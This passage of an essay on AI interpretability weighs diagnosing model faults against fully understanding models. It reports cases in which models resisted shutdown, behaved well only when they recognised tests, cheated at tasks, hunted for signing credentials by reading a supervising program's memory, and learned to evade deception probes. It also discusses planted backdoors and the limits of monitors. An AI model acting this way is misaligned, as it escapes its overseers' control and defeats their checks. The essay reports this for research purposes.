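The training method used to plant a fault affects how easy the fault is to find, and not only because narrow fine-tuning can leave overfitted traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right answer far more often for some training methods than for others. When new models instead learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model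 that already had it, the oracle's average success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.3%.

Mixing in unrelated training text had no consistent effect on the oracle's success. It made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This complicates Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that such mixing hides the traces of fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when they could compare a model with a healthy reference, and often did poorly without one. Their models had only about a billion weights, so the pattern might differ in larger ones.

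Crude training does not always make a planted fault easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some published model organisms had lost much of their ability to hold a normal conversation. Among 19 model organisms, the logit lens revealed the fault more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool may therefore fail on a model organism because careless training has damaged the model in other ways.

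The most direct check is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in models' ordinary answers, then edit the prompts to see what caused it. In one case, a short piece of code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and Gemma 3 27B misread what the code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

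The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions, or those of models from OpenAI and Google.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find than ordinary mistakes because they put something out of place into the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already. The tools tended to describe both the cause and the mistake without connecting them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

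They also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, including the one where Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. An Opus model could guess each cause from only a description of the behaviour, so investigators might have thought of the same causes without the autoencoder.

Editing prompts was a cheap and effective alternative to the white-box tools in this test, at about one or two dollars per investigation. The white-box tools might be more useful for questions that editing prompts can't answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Researchers can't easily design a blind test for such questions because they don't know the answers themselves.

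## Whether diagnosis should come before full understanding

Investigators have already found faults in models that nobody fully understands. That doesn't settle how researchers should divide their time, because a few years spent on understanding might make later diagnoses much better. The argument for putting diagnosis first has five premises:

1. A full understanding of large models is many years away.
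2. A fault is much smaller than the network that contains it.
3. An investigator can make sense of the fault without making sense of the rest.
4. Once she has done so, she will know how to repair it.
5. Developers need safety results before a full understanding is likely to arrive.

Each premise is disputed, and some matter more than others. If the fourth is false, for example, a developer could still use a diagnosis to decide not to release a model.

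### Who holds which position

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave up its goal of reverse engineering models, a change it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Much of this work is diagnosis, but it also includes monitoring models for misuse and controlling what they learn from fine-tuning. The team still regards reverse engineering as one of several reasonable bets.

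In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a check-up for AI models that would work like a brain scan and have a good chance of revealing many kinds of problem, including a tendency to deceive. He expected advances in interpretability to make the scan possible, so he argued for understanding models faster in order to diagnose them.

Jeong wants clinical work on models to begin now but also calls research on their anatomy essential. In Jeong's history of medicine, Vesalius published his anatomy in 1543, and three centuries passed before Rudolf Virchow explained disease in terms of cells. Osler's clinical methods came later still. If work on AI followed the same order, understanding would come before diagnosis. Only one of the five layers of diagnosis planned in Jeong's own programme is complete, and Jeong describes the part about treatment as "entirely theoretical".

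Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability of any kind for years and left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. His doubts don't apply to diagnosis by comparing records or editing prompts, which requires no access to a model's internals.

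### How far away full understanding is

Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think near-complete reverse engineering is still far off. Networks spread concepts over many neurons, and sometimes over several layers. Making sparse autoencoders larger hasn't eliminated their errors. Ablation results are hard to interpret because other parts of the network can compensate for the part removed, which is called self-repair. Models now also work through long tasks in which each step depends on earlier random choices and on the output of other programs, so researchers have to explain more than a single pass through the network.

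Gao replies that the field is moving quickly. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which have over 1,500 channels in total (64 each). Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, but Gao thinks the method could extend to existing ones. The next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

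Gao also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise for an explanation. That is good evidence for the first premise. The number of years is harder to estimate because, as a commenter on Gao's essay points out, AI systems may take over much of the research.

Full understanding may not be possible at all, according to another comment there. A large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in her head. To answer even one question with certainty, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn her answer. If this is right, researchers can only choose between degrees of partial understanding, so there is no case for completing a full account before starting on diagnosis.

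### Whether a fault is smaller than the network

The toxic persona feature is the best evidence for the second premise, because that feature alone distinguished OpenAI's misaligned models from its healthy ones.

Other faults are harder to trace to one place. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an attempt to find where the model's bad habits came from. Researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the misconduct. They then had both the finished model and an earlier version trained only to predict text continue each transcript. The finished model cheated at tasks and overstepped its authority more often than the earlier version, but was slightly less likely to deceive or do something destructive.

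Some of the misconduct was therefore already likely before the later training, so comparing the two versions wouldn't have revealed it as a change. But the finished model had written the opening of each transcript, which may have made the earlier version more likely to misbehave.

The researchers also tried to link the changes in behaviour to particular features inside the network, and mostly failed. A feature's effect could change over the course of the later training. But when they searched the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct, they sometimes found examples that had directly reinforced it. In these cases the cause was small enough to find with a text search, even though its effects on the network were too diffuse to trace. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about causes than about mechanisms. Even causes can be diffuse, though, and Anthropic found no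 single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5.

### Reading a fault in isolation

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Google DeepMind uses this case as its main example. It reports that when Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew very little about how the rest of the model worked.

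In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They did this without examining the model's activations. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused. It had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

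Gao compares such methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values as it runs. Each experiment gives a little information, and the combined results can be misleading. A debugger that shows the program's whole state often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making.

In the Sonnet case, for example, the direction for "this is a test" might also encourage bad behaviour, in which case the steering itself would have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind doubts that it did, but agrees that researchers need to check.

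Some critics go further and call the pragmatic approach a trap. They argue that researchers who use a model's internals need more resources but still have to beat less demanding black-box methods on a chosen task. Work that teaches people something about the network but doesn't improve the score gets dropped. Activation verbalisers may then fail by both standards, since they can describe thoughts the model never had and can't show which part of an activation led to a description.

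DeepMind responds that white-box and black-box methods can both mislead, and that investigators should use either to make predictions and then test them. If a direction represents awareness of being tested, changing it should affect behaviour in ways researchers can predict. A neurologist can rely on a map of normal function for much of this, but someone investigating a model has to check each reading as she goes. Diagnosis is therefore slower but still possible, and an untested reading should count for little, however plausible it sounds.

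### From reading to repair

In one session described in Mythos Preview's system card, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

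A developer might conclude that the feature was causing the misconduct and that she should suppress it. To test such conclusions, the researchers reran sessions from just before the misconduct while strengthening or weakening particular features and directions, including directions for emotions and personality traits.

| What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the feature for unsafe code | Hunted for credentials less, and worked on the task by ordinary means |
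| Strengthened the same feature | Hunted for credentials less, because it more often refused to go on |
| Moderately strengthened features for misconduct, in some other sessions | Misbehaved more |
| Strengthened those features further | Misbehaved less, as refusals took over |
| Added peaceful or relaxed emotions | Deliberated less and took more destructive actions |
| Added frustration or paranoia | Deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions |
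| Added a perfectionist, cautious or analytical personality | Deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions |

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, suppressing such features made the model more aggressive, but in the credential hunt, suppressing them made it less aggressive. The blog is right, though, that the features can restrain the model. Anthropic thinks they represent both the forbidden act and the fact that it is bad. A small increase can lead the model to consider the act, while a large one makes it refuse.

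This case counts against the fourth premise. Someone who read the feature's label correctly still couldn't have predicted what changing it would do, and might have tried to calm a reckless model, which would have made it more destructive. Researchers had to try both directions to learn which was right for each change.

They were able to try both, however, and this is the best argument for diagnosing before fully understanding. A developer can test a repair at several strengths on copies of the model, and keep it only if the behaviour improves and nothing else gets worse. She doesn't need to know in advance why the repair works, but without knowing, she can't be as sure about cases she hasn't tried. For example, DeepMind's clear instruction stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite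 it.

Anthropic believes that the final version of Mythos Preview misbehaved in this way much less often and less severely than the early versions it studied. But after recognising the pattern, Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5, that also showed it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware of breaking the rules at the time.

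### Whether there is time to wait

Google DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the chance that AI as capable as people across most kinds of work will arrive within two to five years of its essay, because it thinks those futures are the most worth trying to influence. To avoid long detours, it aims to find out within two weeks whether a new line of research is working.

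A commenter on the essay objects that nobody makes great discoveries this way. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would succeed within a decade. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much the field needs. But they think it already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it. That supports moving some researchers towards practical problems, but doesn't show that diagnosis has to come first everywhere.

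Gao worries about haste because future AI may work very differently from today's models. A repair that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, as when someone fixes a program by changing settings at random until it runs. DeepMind expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current models if advanced AI comes soon. It also doubts that anyone can tell which basic discoveries would carry over to a different kind of system.

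Diagnostic tools may also become less reliable with use. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. A comment on Gao's essay argues that this limits what practical methods can achieve, and that a deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade. FAR.AI's summary of its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists probes that models learn to evade among the field's inadequate tools. Developers can slow this decline by not training models directly against their tools. Anthropic monitored features while training Mythos Preview and sometimes corrected the problems it found, but never used the features directly as a reward or penalty.

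### Medicine before germ theory

People who favour acting before understanding often point to two nineteenth-century doctors. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis was working in a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and students and the other by midwives. Far more women died of childbed fever in the doctors' clinic. Semmelweis suspected the doctors were carrying something from the corpses they dissected, and had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The clinic's death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848.

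In 1854, John Snow found that London households supplied by a company drawing water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames had more than eight times the cholera death rate of those supplied by a company drawing from further upstream. He also persuaded local officials to remove the handle of a pump in Broad Street, where a cluster of deaths had occurred, though the outbreak was already fading. Scientists didn't generally accept that a bacterium causes cholera until Robert Koch's work in the 1880s.

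Neither man understood infection as later doctors would or needed a full account of the healthy body. But both had a rough idea of the cause, which guided where they looked. Their findings were also harder to accept without a convincing mechanism. Many of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his, and handwashing became standard only decades later.

Doctors have also done great harm by treating conditions they misunderstood. For centuries they bled patients to restore a supposed balance of bodily fluids. In the 1940s and early 1950s many hospitals gave premature babies high levels of oxygen, which helped them breathe but blinded thousands.

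A more recent case resembles feature suppression. Cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. In a trial published in 1991, two of these drugs did suppress them but made death more likely. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

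Doctors had an elaborate theory to justify bleeding and a plausible one for the heart drugs, but these theories didn't protect patients. Researchers found the harm by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, just as comparisons between clinics and between water companies had revealed the causes of disease. This supports testing every repair to an AI model against an unrepaired copy, and measuring the outcome developers care about as well as the sign they set out to remove.

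Snow's method relied on counting deaths, so it could identify a dangerous water supply after hundreds of people had died, but it couldn't have shown in advance that a new supply was safe. Developers can learn from goblins or wrong train times in the same way, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to get their data.

### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

An investigator needs only one convincing example to show that a model has a fault, but to certify the model as healthy, she has to rule out every serious fault, including kinds nobody has thought of.

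Suppose the railway's developer tests her model on 10,000 conversations and sees no serious failures. By the same calculation as for the 13 clean models that Microsoft's scanner passed, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious failures is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model has a million conversations a day, it could still fail seriously in up to about 300 of them.

Diagnosing a model by testing it assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. In its automated tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns that it suspected it was being tested, usually without saying so, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary programming work inside the company, Anthropic found such signs in seven, or 0.3%. When researchers suppressed this awareness in an earlier version of the model, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly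 more common.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. The company says it could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their faults appear only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed little danger at that level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for stronger models.

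METR reviewed the report's argument in October. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed.

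This result counts against using diagnosis to certify models. If safety depends mostly on what a model can't yet do, the assurance will weaken as models become more capable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has gaps.

Understanding would have to be nearly complete to solve the problem. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, one participant measures explanations by replacing parts of a model with them and testing how well the result predicts text. Small, old models already achieve most of GPT-4's performance on this measure, because so much of the score comes from basic grammar and common phrases. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce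 it to the level of GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could therefore include everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

Another participant doubts that usefulness requires 99%, since the important differences may lie in a few identifiable places, but thinks ruling out deception by listing every feature would require about 99.9%. The best explanation they discuss of a single component, an attention head in the small GPT-2, captured 77% of the head's effect by a generous measure and 30–40% by a stricter one. For some simple networks, cryptographic theorems rule out any efficient test for backdoors.

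The need for certification is therefore a strong reason to keep trying to understand how models normally work, but not a reason to postpone diagnosis. Developers already release models without certification, and diagnosis lets them fix faults before users encounter them.

### What diagnosis borrows from understanding

Diagnosis and research into how models normally work also depend on each other to some extent. Comparing records, bisecting a training run and editing prompts require no theory of a network's internals. Steering and probes draw on research into those internals, particularly the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations.

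Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come directly from the attempt to understand networks. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to translate any activation into a readable form. It didn't succeed, and now thinks a purpose-built dataset is usually better than an SAE when researchers know what they are looking for. But it still values SAEs for finding things nobody expected.

Anthropic used them this way to monitor Mythos Preview's training, flagging transcripts in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually active. In one transcript, the model had been asked to delete some files, but a bug in the task left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding this workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions, but the answer looked good, so a developer checking only answers would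 have had no reason to open the transcript.

Diagnosis can in turn help research on understanding by giving researchers a way to test their explanations. DeepMind's team regrets spending so long judging its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations, because nobody knew what level of accuracy would be useful. The team learned more from trying them on practical tasks, and suggests judging reverse engineering by its usefulness on such tasks too. Hidden-motive games such as Anthropic's are one way to do this. Gao suggests his team's methods might explain one small part of an existing model, which is roughly what someone investigating a fault would want.
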